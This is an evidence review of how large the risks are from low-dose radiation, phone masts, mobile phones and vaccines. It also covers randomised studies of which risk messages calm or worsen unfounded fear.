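Most regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The main evidence for it comes from studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, many of whom received large doses in an instant. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, estimates from such data that the added cancer risk is about 5.5% per sievert (1,000 mSv).

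A CT scan of the abdomen gives a dose of around 10 mSv (0.01 sieverts), as much as three to five years of natural background radiation. At 5.5% per sievert, the added cancer risk is 0.055%, or roughly 1 in 1,800. If 10,000 people each had one such scan, the model would predict five or six extra cancers on top of the about 4,000 that would occur anyway. People in Greece received less than 1 mSv from the Chernobyl fallout, which by the same calculation gives a risk below 1 in 18,000. These figures are averages over all ages, and children face a higher risk per millisievert than older people do.

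Nobody can check the 1 in 1,800 figure just by counting cancers. If 40% of people develop cancer, the rates in two groups of a million people each will typically differ by about 0.07 percentage points through chance alone, more than the 0.055 points that a 1 in 1,800 risk would add. Each group would need over six million people before the expected difference reached twice the typical chance difference, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

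Nuclear workers offer a way round part of this problem because they wear badges that record their doses over many years. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 of them in France, Britain and the United States, in a project known as INWORKS. Of the 103,553 who had died, 28,089 had died of solid cancers, meaning cancers other than those of the blood. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray of radiation, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (For X-rays and gamma rays, a milligray, or mGy, is about the same as a millisievert.)

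Hardly any workers received a whole gray. The average dose was about 18 mGy. At 52% per gray, that raises the death rate by about 0.9%, so radiation would account for around 250 of the 28,089 deaths. Richardson and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the lower doses, where the model is disputed.

| Workers' total dose | Rise in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
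|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The rise in cancer deaths per gray does not fade even when the analysis is limited to doses below 50 mGy, as it should if small doses were harmless. Below 20 mGy, the confidence interval is so wide that the data fit anything from a benefit to a serious harm. INWORKS had no smoking records, but smoking probably doesn't explain the result. Excluding lung cancer, the rise was still 46% per gray, and deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking commonly causes, showed little relation to dose.

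The evidence has weaknesses, though. Among workers hired before 1958, the rise was 20% per gray, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 122% among those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, which may account for some of the gap. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) found that the longer follow-up of the early workers did not fully explain it either. Workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, had a risk per gray that was a quarter to a third of the INWORKS figure. Because radiation accounts for about 1% of the deaths, even a small unrecorded difference between high-dose and low-dose workers could distort the result.

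The biological case against the model is that cells repair damaged DNA, perhaps almost perfectly when the damage is slight. Some scientists go further and argue for hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes places with high natural radiation and low cancer rates, but notes that many of them are at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, seemed to have unusually little cancer, but a later study found no difference in cancer between people there whose homes had high and low radon levels.

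The model recently survived a hostile review. A presidential order in May 2025 told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider it, saying that it lacked a "sound scientific basis", as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. In the rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC accepted that the model may overstate the danger of very low doses, but found no alternative that scientists agree on. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. The agency was under political pressure to reach the opposite conclusion, so its decision to keep a linear model is stronger evidence than a routine endorsement would be. (It did propose to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which critics oppose.)

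INWORKS suggests that the standard estimate could also be too low. According to the NRC document, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancer. At the rate INWORKS found, a dose of 10 mGy would raise that share by a relative 0.52%, or about 0.1 percentage points, which is roughly 1 extra death per 1,000 people. The ICRP's figure is smaller partly because it halves the solid-cancer risk seen at high doses, on the theory that slow exposure gives cells time to recover. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the ICRP's also gives some weight to cancers that people survive. For someone worried about a scan, the ICRP's 1 in 1,800 is a fair central estimate, but the true figure could be zero or about twice as high.

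### Phones, masts and cancer

The tenant who asks about the phone mast will soon come across the words "possibly carcinogenic". The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), gave radiofrequency fields that classification, Group 2B, in 2011. IARC classifies things by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. Group 1, for proven carcinogens, includes both tobacco smoking and processed meat, although smoking kills far more people. Group 2B is for weaker evidence. In June 2026 a working group added three plastic softeners used in vinyl flooring to Group 2B, even though it judged the evidence of cancer in humans inadequate (IARC, 2026).

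The 2011 decision relied mainly on two large case-control studies, which asked people with and without brain tumours about their past phone use. Some analyses linked phones to glioma, a brain cancer, and to acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve between the ear and the brain. This method is prone to bias because people with a tumour may search their memories harder or blame the phone. Healthy phone users may also be more willing than non-users to take part.

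*Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* (Choi, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2020) pooled 46 case-control studies and found no overall link between phone use and tumours, but a higher risk above 1,000 hours of calls, or about 16 minutes a day for ten years. Results also differed by research group. Regular users had 15% higher odds of a tumour in studies by the Swedish researcher Lennart Hardell's group, but 19% lower odds in studies from the international Interphone project. Phones are very unlikely to prevent tumours, so the 19% reduction probably comes from errors in the studies, and errors of that size could also explain the 15% increase.

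WHO has since commissioned twelve systematic reviews, which collect and grade all the research on a question by rules set in advance. More than 80 scientists spent four years on them, according to *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses for the WHO assessment of health effects* (2025). The scientists graded their confidence in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Observational studies of people normally get a moderate grade at best, because researchers can't randomly assign volunteers to decades of phone use.

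The review of human cancer received that grade for the most important outcomes. It covered 63 studies and found that mobile phones did not raise the risk of brain cancer and radio and television transmitters did not raise the risk of childhood leukaemia. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026), written by two members of the review team, describes the review and adds a check that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Between 1995 and 2020, almost everyone in New Zealand acquired a mobile phone, while glioma became slightly less common. If phones had raised the risk for all users by 15%, the increase should have been visible in the national figures, even with a delay of 20 years.

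There is less evidence about masts. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2025), the second part of the human review, found only one study of masts and the less common cancers. That study found no link, but a single study is limited evidence. The physics is more reassuring for the tenant. The power that reaches a person falls with the square of the distance, and rooftop antennas send most of it outwards rather than down into the building. The tenant's own phone, held against the head, is usually a stronger source, and researchers have studied phones far more thoroughly.

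### The dispute over the rat studies

The WHO review of animal research, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025), reached a more worrying conclusion. It examined 52 studies and reported high certainty that exposure increased glioma and schwannoma of the heart, a cancer that starts in the cells around nerves, in male rats. IARC had found limited evidence for tumours of the same two cell types in people. But Mevissen and colleagues warned that applying the rat results to humans is "particularly complex", since no one knows how the fields would cause cancer or which measure of dose matters.

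Most of the findings rest on a very large experiment by the US National Toxicology Program, which exposed the whole bodies of rats to strong fields for hours a day over about two years. The unexposed male rats died earlier than the exposed ones, so they had less time to develop tumours. Mevissen and colleagues did not pool the studies, because they thought the experiments were too different.

In March 2026 Belenki and colleagues, at Germany's radiation protection office, published a re-analysis that did pool them. Exposed rats had 3.3 times the odds of malignant glioma (confidence interval 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 times the odds of heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). Because these intervals are so wide, Belenki and colleagues lowered the certainty of the evidence from high to low. Mevissen's team replied that results from different rat strains should not be averaged, and that with rare cancers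 a positive study should outweigh a negative one. They conceded many of the other errors. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, covers the exchange in its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) and sides firmly with the Germans. The agency employs Karipidis, who led the human review.

New experiments are stronger evidence here than either side's statistics. In 2026, teams in South Korea and Japan published coordinated rat studies designed to test the American result, and neither found a significant increase in tumours. The heart schwannoma finding still has some support, since even the German re-analysis gives an interval above 1. But "high certainty" is hard to defend after two studies failed to reproduce the finding.

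Other critics think the WHO reviews are too reassuring. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that many of the pooled analyses had few studies, left out relevant ones or combined very different experiments, and concludes that they "provide no assurance of safety". Elwood and Karipidis partly agree, because on many topics the evidence was too poor to show a risk or rule one out. The critique makes a weaker case that phones are dangerous, because it relies heavily on animal studies. Exposed animals had lighter fetuses and fewer pregnancies, with moderate certainty. The reviews of human studies found no such effects, but that evidence is weak, so the question is still open. *Scientific review links cell phone radiation to negative pregnancy outcomes* (Environmental Health News, November 2026) reported on a new review that found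 evidence suggesting a risk of preterm birth and fetal heart abnormalities. If a pregnant woman asks about her phone, an assistant should tell her that the evidence is poor and conflicting, which is less comforting than the answer on brain cancer.

Official wording adds to the confusion. In October 2025 the French health agency ANSES decided that it was "not possible to conclude" from the evidence whether radiofrequency fields cause cancer. Few readers would guess that this is the lowest level of concern on the agency's scale. ARPANSA objects that the phrase makes the evidence sound as uncertain for well-studied cancers as for little-studied ones. But the title of ARPANSA's own summary, *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026), makes the French finding sound more certain than it was.

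IARC has not re-evaluated radiofrequency fields since 2011. Its advisers made a new evaluation a high priority and suggested the second half of the 2025–2029 period, according to EMF-Portal, a research database. IARC's director had wanted to wait for the Asian rat studies, as Microwave News reported in *IARC Will Soon Reassess RF Cancer Risk*. Those studies have now been published, but the meetings on IARC's calendar up to October 2027 cover cannabis, lead and cadmium. An assistant that tells people in late 2026 that radiofrequency fields are classed as "possibly carcinogenic" is therefore correct, provided it also explains what the class means.

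### Blinded tests of electromagnetic hypersensitivity

Some people report headaches, tiredness or burning skin near phones, Wi-Fi or masts, and call the condition electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Researchers can test this claim much more directly than a link to cancer because the symptoms come on quickly. In a provocation trial, volunteers sit near a device that is sometimes transmitting and sometimes only appears to be. In the best trials, neither the volunteers nor the staff know when it was transmitting until the trial is over.

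Rubin and colleagues (2006) tested 60 people who said that mobile phones gave them headaches and 60 who did not. In the sensitive group, 60% believed a phone signal was on when it was, and 63% believed so when it was off. Their headaches were about as bad in both conditions, and a few reacted so strongly to the fake exposure that they had to stop. A later review by Rubin and colleagues (2010) covered 46 double-blind experiments with 1,175 sensitive volunteers and found no robust evidence that the fields caused the symptoms.

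The pain in these trials was real, and was most likely caused by the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. The WHO review of volunteer experiments also found, with high or moderate confidence, that the fields did not produce symptoms. But most sessions are short, so they provide little evidence about slow effects. The Swiss government's expert group adds that the studies can't rule out a small, unusually sensitive minority, according to ARPANSA's *Swiss Expert Group (BERENIS)* (2026). So far nobody has reliably shown that they belong to such a minority.

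### Vaccines and autism

The evidence is strongest on the parent's question. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) used Denmark's national registers to follow 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, about 95% of whom received the MMR vaccine. Doctors diagnosed 6,517 of the children with autism. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of diagnosis in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), where 1 means no difference. Vaccinated children were therefore slightly less likely to be diagnosed, though the difference could be due to chance. The study found no increased risk from the vaccine among children with an autistic brother or sister, and no cluster of diagnoses in the period after the injection.

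A newer suspicion concerns aluminium salts, which manufacturers add to several childhood vaccines (though not to MMR) to strengthen the immune response. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson et al., 2025) examined 50 conditions in 1.2 million Danish children. For each extra milligram of aluminium received by age two, the hazard ratio for neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, was 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97). Nearly every child had received some aluminium, so the study mostly compared larger amounts with smaller ones. Critics, including US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., objected that it lacked a proper unvaccinated group. Kennedy asked the journal to retract the study, but it refused. The criticism limits what the study can show about aluminium compared with none, but if aluminium caused these conditions, children who received more of it should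 have had higher rates of them.

As with the Interphone figures, a hidden difference between the groups is a more plausible explanation for the aluminium result than aluminium protecting children. For example, parents who notice early signs of a problem may delay vaccinations, which would make the less vaccinated children look worse off. Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for errors of this kind.

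### What "not ruled out" means

No study of any hazard can completely rule out an effect, because no confidence interval has zero width, but a study can limit how large the effect could be. US health officials have said since 2025 that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The Danish MMR study limits any increase in risk to about 2%, since the top of its confidence interval is 1.02. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean at most about one extra case per 5,000 vaccinated children, and the data fit a small decrease better.

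If a bias in the study pushed the result down from 1 to 0.93, correcting for it would raise the upper limit to about 1.10, or one extra case per 1,000. An increase of that size could not explain the growth in autism diagnoses, which in the United States rose from about 1 in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 to 1 in 31 in 2022. A vulnerable minority could still exist, but it would have to be small, because the Danish figures include such children too.

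The same method works for the other hazards.

| Exposure and illness | Largest increase the data allow | Roughly, in extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine and autism | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Mobile phones and brain cancer (New Zealand trends) | 15% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 mSv of radiation and fatal solid cancer (INWORKS) | 0.8% | 1 in 650 |

Radiation has the smallest percentage in the table but the largest absolute risk, because fatal cancer is already common. The radiation limit also depends on the linear model, which uses data from higher doses to narrow the estimate at 10 mSv. Data from only the INWORKS workers with doses below 20 mGy would be compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 120. The table has no row for masts because there are too few good studies to set a useful limit. "Not ruled out" therefore allows for a much smaller possible risk with MMR than with masts, and people can't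 tell the difference unless the answer includes a number.

### Known side effects of vaccines

Vaccines also have undisputed side effects, and an answer that omits them is inaccurate even if it is right about autism. The best summary of the side effects of MMR is a Cochrane review by Di Pietrantonj and colleagues (2021). Oster and colleagues (2022) counted cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, reported in the United States within a week of a dose of an mRNA Covid-19 vaccine. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published lower myocarditis rates for a more recent version of the vaccines.

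| Vaccine and side effect | Approximate frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MMR: seizure caused by fever | 1 in 1,150 to 1 in 1,700 doses | Di Pietrantonj and colleagues |
| MMR: low platelets, which can cause bleeding | 1 in 40,000 doses | Di Pietrantonj and colleagues |
| Covid-19 (Pfizer, second dose): myocarditis, males aged 16–17 | 1 in 9,400 doses | Oster and colleagues |
| Covid-19 (mRNA, 2023–24 version): myocarditis or inflammation of the heart's lining, males aged 12–24 | 1 in 37,000 doses | FDA |
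| The same, everyone from 6 months to 64 years | 1 in 125,000 doses | FDA |

Fever seizures frighten parents but rarely do lasting harm, and the platelet problem usually clears up without treatment. Severe allergic reactions are rarer, at around 1 in a million doses for vaccines in general and about 5 in a million for the mRNA vaccines. MMR contains weakened live viruses, so children with severe immune deficiencies should not have it. Measles itself causes brain inflammation in about 1 in 1,000 patients and kills 1 to 3 in 1,000. A fair comparison also has to include the chance of catching measles, which is low where most people are vaccinated and high in an outbreak.

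Researchers can detect a platelet disorder in 1 in 40,000 children but can't exclude an autism risk of 1 in 5,000. The platelet disorder appears within about six weeks of the injection and is so rare in toddlers that a few extra cases stand out. Autism is much more common, so a few extra cases would be hard to notice among those that happen anyway.

The myocarditis figures vary more than tenfold with age, sex and the version of the vaccine, so a 16-year-old boy and his grandmother who ask whether the Covid-19 vaccine is safe for the heart need different numbers. Most patients in the American reports no longer had symptoms when they left hospital, but the reporting system relies on people sending in cases and probably missed some.

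## Which messages calm unfounded fear, and which make it worse?

An accurate answer about a vaccine or a phone mast can leave someone as frightened as before, or more so. Researchers study this by randomly assigning people to groups, giving the groups different messages and comparing their responses with those of a control group. Most experiments measure what people believe, how threatened they feel or whether they intend to vaccinate. Few use vaccination records, even though people often change their beliefs without changing what they do.

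### Correcting a false belief

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues tested four messages about MMR on 1,759 American parents. One group read an official text explaining that studies had found no link between the vaccine and autism. Others read about the symptoms of measles, mumps and rubella, read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, or saw photographs of sick children. A control group read about feeding birds.

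The autism text cut the odds of stronger agreement that vaccines cause autism by 45%, but it also made some parents less willing to vaccinate. Among the third who liked vaccines least, about 45% of those who read it said they were very likely to give MMR to a future child, compared with 70% in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents defended their dislike of vaccines by thinking of other worries about them.

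The frightening messages did no better. In the same sceptical third of parents, the mother's story raised the share who thought serious side effects were very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. The photographs strengthened belief that vaccines cause autism, although they were not about autism. None of the four messages made parents more willing to vaccinate.

The study became well-known evidence for the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the attitude it was meant to weaken. The drop in willingness is large, but it comes from one third of the sample, split into five groups of roughly 120 parents each. The study also measured willingness with a single question about a hypothetical child.

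In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) reported a broader backfire among 120 people. A week after reading a list of vaccine myths paired with facts, participants believed more strongly in side effects and the autism link than the control group did. One explanation was that repeating a myth makes it familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) did not replicate the earlier result in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. They gave the same materials to 380 British adults but measured each belief with seven questions instead of one. Reading the myths and facts immediately reduced both false beliefs. No message backfired, either then or a week later, even among the most hesitant third of participants.

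A correction can seem to backfire when it hasn't, because people's answers vary from one questionnaire to the next. In one study, 5% of people had more misconceptions immediately after reading myths and facts than before. In the control group, which had read about avoiding medical errors, 20% did. So if someone seems more worried after a correction, the correction may not be the cause.

Ecker and colleagues did not reuse Nyhan's text, so they can't rule out the drop in willingness to vaccinate that Nyhan reported. But other researchers have also struggled to reproduce the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Backfire is too small and too rare a risk to justify leaving a false belief uncorrected.

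Explaining why a myth is false seems to help. Ecker and colleagues gave another group the same myths, labelled as false but without the facts, and saw no clear effect. Describing the Danish MMR study to the parent is therefore probably more effective than just saying that the autism link is a myth. But even the version with the facts didn't change people's stated willingness to vaccinate.

### Precautions and alarming films

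Health agencies often say phones and masts are safe within the legal limits, then suggest precautions anyway. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested how people react to this combination. They gave 246 Austrians, mostly students, a short text saying that international exposure limits protect the public. Three of the four groups also read about a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's stricter limits.

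Participants then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog" on a seven-point scale. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, whichever precaution it was. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the added text said that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. Reading this lowered trust in health protection, although consultation is supposed to build trust.

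Wiedemann and Schütz conclude that people take a precaution as a sign that the danger may be real. According to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, most later experiments also found that precautionary information raised concern. In one of them, however, brochures that covered only technical matters raised it too, so simply mentioning the subject may be enough. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (2016), Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft did not reproduce the original effect in about 1,700 Australians. Explaining how well the precautions work made using a phone without them seem riskier.

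Greater concern is sometimes reasonable. The evidence on phone use during pregnancy is poor and conflicting, and suggesting a precaution to a pregnant woman who asks about her phone conveys that uncertainty. A tenant who lives under a phone mast is more likely to hear "it is safe, but keep your distance" as a contradiction.

Alarming reports can increase symptoms as well as worry. Witthöft and Rubin (2013) showed 147 volunteers either a television report on the possible dangers of Wi-Fi or a film about data security. All of them then spent 15 minutes believing they were exposed to a Wi-Fi signal, though there was none. More than half reported symptoms that they blamed on the signal, including many who had seen the data security film, so believing they were exposed was enough for some. The Wi-Fi report increased symptoms among people who were already anxious. It also made those who blamed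 the signal more likely to think they were sensitive to electromagnetic fields.

This is another example of the nocebo effect, but here the experimenters controlled the source of the expectation. *Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance Attributed to Electromagnetic Fields*, a study of British newspapers, describes one way a warning could produce this effect, by leading people to search their bodies for symptoms and find ones they would otherwise have ignored.

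The effect is easy to exaggerate. In China, young adults who watched a video about the hazards of mobile phones reported more headaches, tiredness and poor concentration than a control group. But nearly all the difference was between answers of "not at all" and "weak", and *An Experimental Study of Effects of Media Implication on Self-Report Symptoms* calls the effects "really minor".

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Complaints about Australian wind farms came mainly from places where campaigners had publicised health risks, according to *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines*, and two states with wind farms but no such campaigns had no complaints. However, campaigners may also go where people are already unhappy. Dieudonné (2020), in *Answer to Böhmert et al*, objects that the experiments are unrealistic and do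 not explain where beliefs about harmful fields come from. The experiments show that a film can cause mild symptoms within minutes, but not that news reports cause years of illness. An assistant that answers a question about Wi-Fi with a long list of symptoms "some people report" might have a similar small effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### The contraceptive pill scare

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins. The warning was true. Each year about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had such a clot, compared with about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones, so the absolute risk rose by about 1 in 7,000. Only one or two clots in a hundred are fatal.

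Newspapers and broadcasters reported the doubling, and many women stopped taking the pill, some without switching to another contraceptive. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1990, but rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1996. Gigerenzer, who often uses the case to warn about relative risks, blames the scare for about 13,000 abortions. Pregnancy causes clots in roughly 4 women in 7,000, so women who became pregnant because they avoided the pill had a higher risk of the clots they feared than if they had kept taking it.

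Given the timing, the scare probably caused most of the rise. But this was not an experiment, and nobody knows how many women would have kept taking the pill if the headlines had given the risk as "one extra clot per 7,000 women".

Experiments show that the format of a statistic changes how large an effect seems. A Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues (2011) collected 35 studies of ways to present medical statistics. People thought a treatment's benefit was 0.41 standard deviations larger when they saw it as a relative reduction than when they saw it in absolute terms, and they found the relative format 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive. Most of these studies described treatment benefits to people with no particular reason to be afraid, so they are only indirect evidence about frightening risks.

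The review also supports natural frequencies, which count people instead of giving percentages. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test finds 9 of them but also gives a false alarm to 90 healthy people. Readers can then easily see that only 9 of the 99 people who test positive are ill. When the same facts are given as percentages (1%, 90% and about 9%), many people, including doctors, think a positive result almost certainly means disease.

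Icon arrays show risks as pictures, usually by colouring in some of a hundred small figures. They can help people who struggle with numbers, but they do not reliably reduce fear. Ecker and colleagues tested a version in which green, yellow and red figures compared the complications of measles, mumps and rubella with those of the vaccine. It had no significant effect on beliefs or hesitancy. The researchers suspect that people did not study it closely enough.

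Rare risks are also hard to show accurately in a small array. One red figure among a hundred would make the extra risk from the newer pills look 70 times larger than it is, and an accurate picture would need 7,000 figures. For most vaccine side effects, a plain sentence such as "about 1 child in 40,000" is probably better.

### Bananas and transatlantic flights

Few people know whether 0.1 mSv of radiation is a lot, so scientists often compare doses with something familiar. Eating a banana gives a dose of about 0.0001 mSv because bananas contain naturally radioactive potassium. A transatlantic flight gives roughly 0.08 mSv from cosmic rays. People in Greece received a smaller dose from the Chernobyl fallout than they would have from about a dozen such flights.

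The comparison with flying quickly helps someone who is asking about scale. It can offend someone who is asking why a power company exposed their children without permission. Passengers choose to fly and get a journey in return, whereas fallout is involuntary, which is one of the qualities that make nuclear power a dread risk. The speaker may seem to be arguing that anyone who accepts flights must accept fallout.

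Some comparisons with everyday sources of radiation also mislead. The body keeps its potassium level steady, so eating more bananas hardly changes a person's dose over time. A whole-body figure can hide the dose to one organ, such as the thyroid. A comparison with flights would therefore have been poor guidance for a Belarusian family deciding whether to drink the milk in May 1986, just after the Chernobyl accident.

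There is more advice than evidence about which messages calm unfounded fear. In a 1988 manual, Covello, Sandman and Slovic recommended comparing a risk with the same risk at another time, or with an official limit, and warned against comparing it with unrelated risks such as driving. When Roth and colleagues (1990) asked members of the public to rate 14 comparisons about a chemical plant, the ratings did not match the manual's predictions. It is sensible to compare a radiation dose with natural background radiation before comparing it with the dose from eating a banana, but no good trial shows that this calms people.

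### Information and vaccination rates

Vaccine education seems to raise vaccination rates a little. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy* (Labbé, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 randomised trials and found that people who received education were 10% more likely to get vaccinated than those who received usual care (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). If 50 in 100 people would get vaccinated with usual care, 55 would with education. Many of the studies were of poor quality, and they included plenty of people who had no fear of vaccines.

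Information probably helps most where people lack it. *Evidence-based discussion increases childhood vaccination uptake* (Andersson, Cockcroft and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in one of the poorest districts of Balochistan, Pakistan. In 18 randomly chosen areas, groups of men and women met three times to discuss local vaccination rates and the costs and benefits of vaccinating. More children got their vaccines in those areas than in 14 comparison areas. But where parents already know the basics, more facts make little or no difference to their attitudes or intentions, according to *A World without Measles and Rubella*, a review of vaccine hesitancy.

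Changing the wording of messages has also had disappointing results. *Vaccine communication*, another review, cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which messages about the harm of not vaccinating were no more persuasive overall than those about the benefits of vaccinating. In 2024 an American trial compared standard Covid-19 messages with two newer kinds, one that warned people about misleading arguments in advance and one that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* reports that between 0.9% and 1.6% of each group got vaccinated within four weeks. These results rule out a dramatic benefit from the newer messages, but with so few vaccinations the trial could have missed a modest one.

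Much larger trials have found gains from simple reminders. Milkman and colleagues (2022) sent 22 different text messages about flu vaccination to nearly 690,000 customers of Walmart pharmacies. On average the messages raised vaccination by 2 percentage points, and the most effective ones told people that a flu shot was waiting for them. Such reminders are useful for people who forget or put off getting vaccinated, but they offer little to someone who is afraid of the vaccine.

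### Announcements and motivational interviews

A doctor can tell a parent that "Sara is due for 2 shots today", or ask how the parent feels about vaccines. The first is a presumptive announcement, because it assumes the parent will agree. In *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 30 clinics in North Carolina to training in announcements, training in open conversations, or no training.

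Pharmacy Times' *Conversation a powerful motivator to get more people vaccinated* reports that training clinics to use announcements raised HPV vaccination by about five percentage points more than no training. Contrary to the headline, vaccination changed little at clinics trained to hold conversations. Because the trial measured vaccinations rather than intentions, it is strong evidence that announcements increase vaccination, but not that they calm anyone. They may work mainly on parents who had no strong objection. *A Scoping Review of Influences on HPV Vaccine Uptake* warns that rural patients who value self-sufficiency may trust a doctor less for using them.

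Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, studied only parents with negative views of vaccines. Their trial covered 937 parents of young babies at 24 clinics. Trained clinicians began with an announcement. If a parent objected, the clinician switched to motivational interviewing, a counselling style that involves asking open questions, reflecting the answers back and asking permission before giving information. It aims to help people work through their own mixed feelings.

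By 19 months, 22% of the children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18% in the other clinics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinics did better with the training in Washington State but not in Colorado, although the researchers had not planned to test the states separately. Announcements have therefore not been shown to work with reluctant parents.

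Motivational interviewing has its best results in maternity wards. In Quebec's PromoVac study, research assistants spent about 20 minutes with each mother a day or two after the birth. Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018) found in *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* that 75.9% of these mothers' babies were fully vaccinated at seven months, compared with 68.6% of babies whose mothers had not been approached. The study was not randomised, and the comparison babies were three times as likely to have needed neonatal care. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, babies in the interview group were still 8% more likely to be fully vaccinated.

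In a larger project, PromoVaQ, researchers randomly assigned 2,695 parents at four Quebec hospitals to have an interview about vaccines or not. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (2019), by Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, reports that the share of parents certain they would vaccinate rose from 78% before the interview to 90% immediately after it. But this rise can't be compared with a control group, because parents who had no interview did not fill in the second questionnaire. Parents may also have wanted to please the interviewer after a friendly talk. The main outcome in the trial's protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, was actual vaccination, with results expected in 2019, but those results do not seem to have been published.

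A French trial provides better evidence that the effect on attitudes lasts. In *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers*, Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 733 new mothers to an interview with a midwife or a leaflet. Seven months later, hesitancy had fallen by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the interview group and 4.1 in the leaflet group. After statistical adjustment, including for mothers who dropped out, the gap grew from 4.3 points to 10.1. Only 407 mothers answered the later survey, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on that adjustment. The trial did not measure vaccination, which is compulsory for French infants.

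Randomised trials that did measure vaccination are less encouraging. Labbé and colleagues found only four that compared motivational interviewing with usual care. Together, they showed a 7% increase in vaccination, with a confidence interval from a 22% decrease to a 45% increase. In *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) then found that training 1,575 staff in the technique made no significant difference to Covid-19 vaccination among 338,718 American veterans.

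That trial is less decisive than its size suggests, because it randomly assigned only ten healthcare facilities, some training sessions lasted ten minutes, and few staff attended the follow-ups. It is a fair test of a short course for busy staff, but it provides only weak evidence about the effect of a skilled 20-minute interview. Motivational interviewing probably makes people less hesitant, but nobody has yet shown reliably that it gets more of them vaccinated.

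### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest, which is not the same as from the largest effect to the smallest.

| Approach | Quality of the evidence | Likely effect | Does it need a clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute instead of relative numbers | Many randomised experiments, mostly about treatments | The risk seems less inflated; effect on fear little tested | No |
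| Correction with an explanation | Several randomised experiments | Fewer false beliefs, little change in intention | No |
| Vaccine education | 55 randomised trials, many of them poor | About 10% more people vaccinated | Sometimes |
| Presumptive announcement | One good trial; no clear benefit for reluctant parents when combined with interviewing | About five points more HPV vaccination | Yes |
| Motivational interviewing | One randomised trial on lasting attitudes, with many dropouts; weak results on uptake | Less hesitancy | A trained person, so far |
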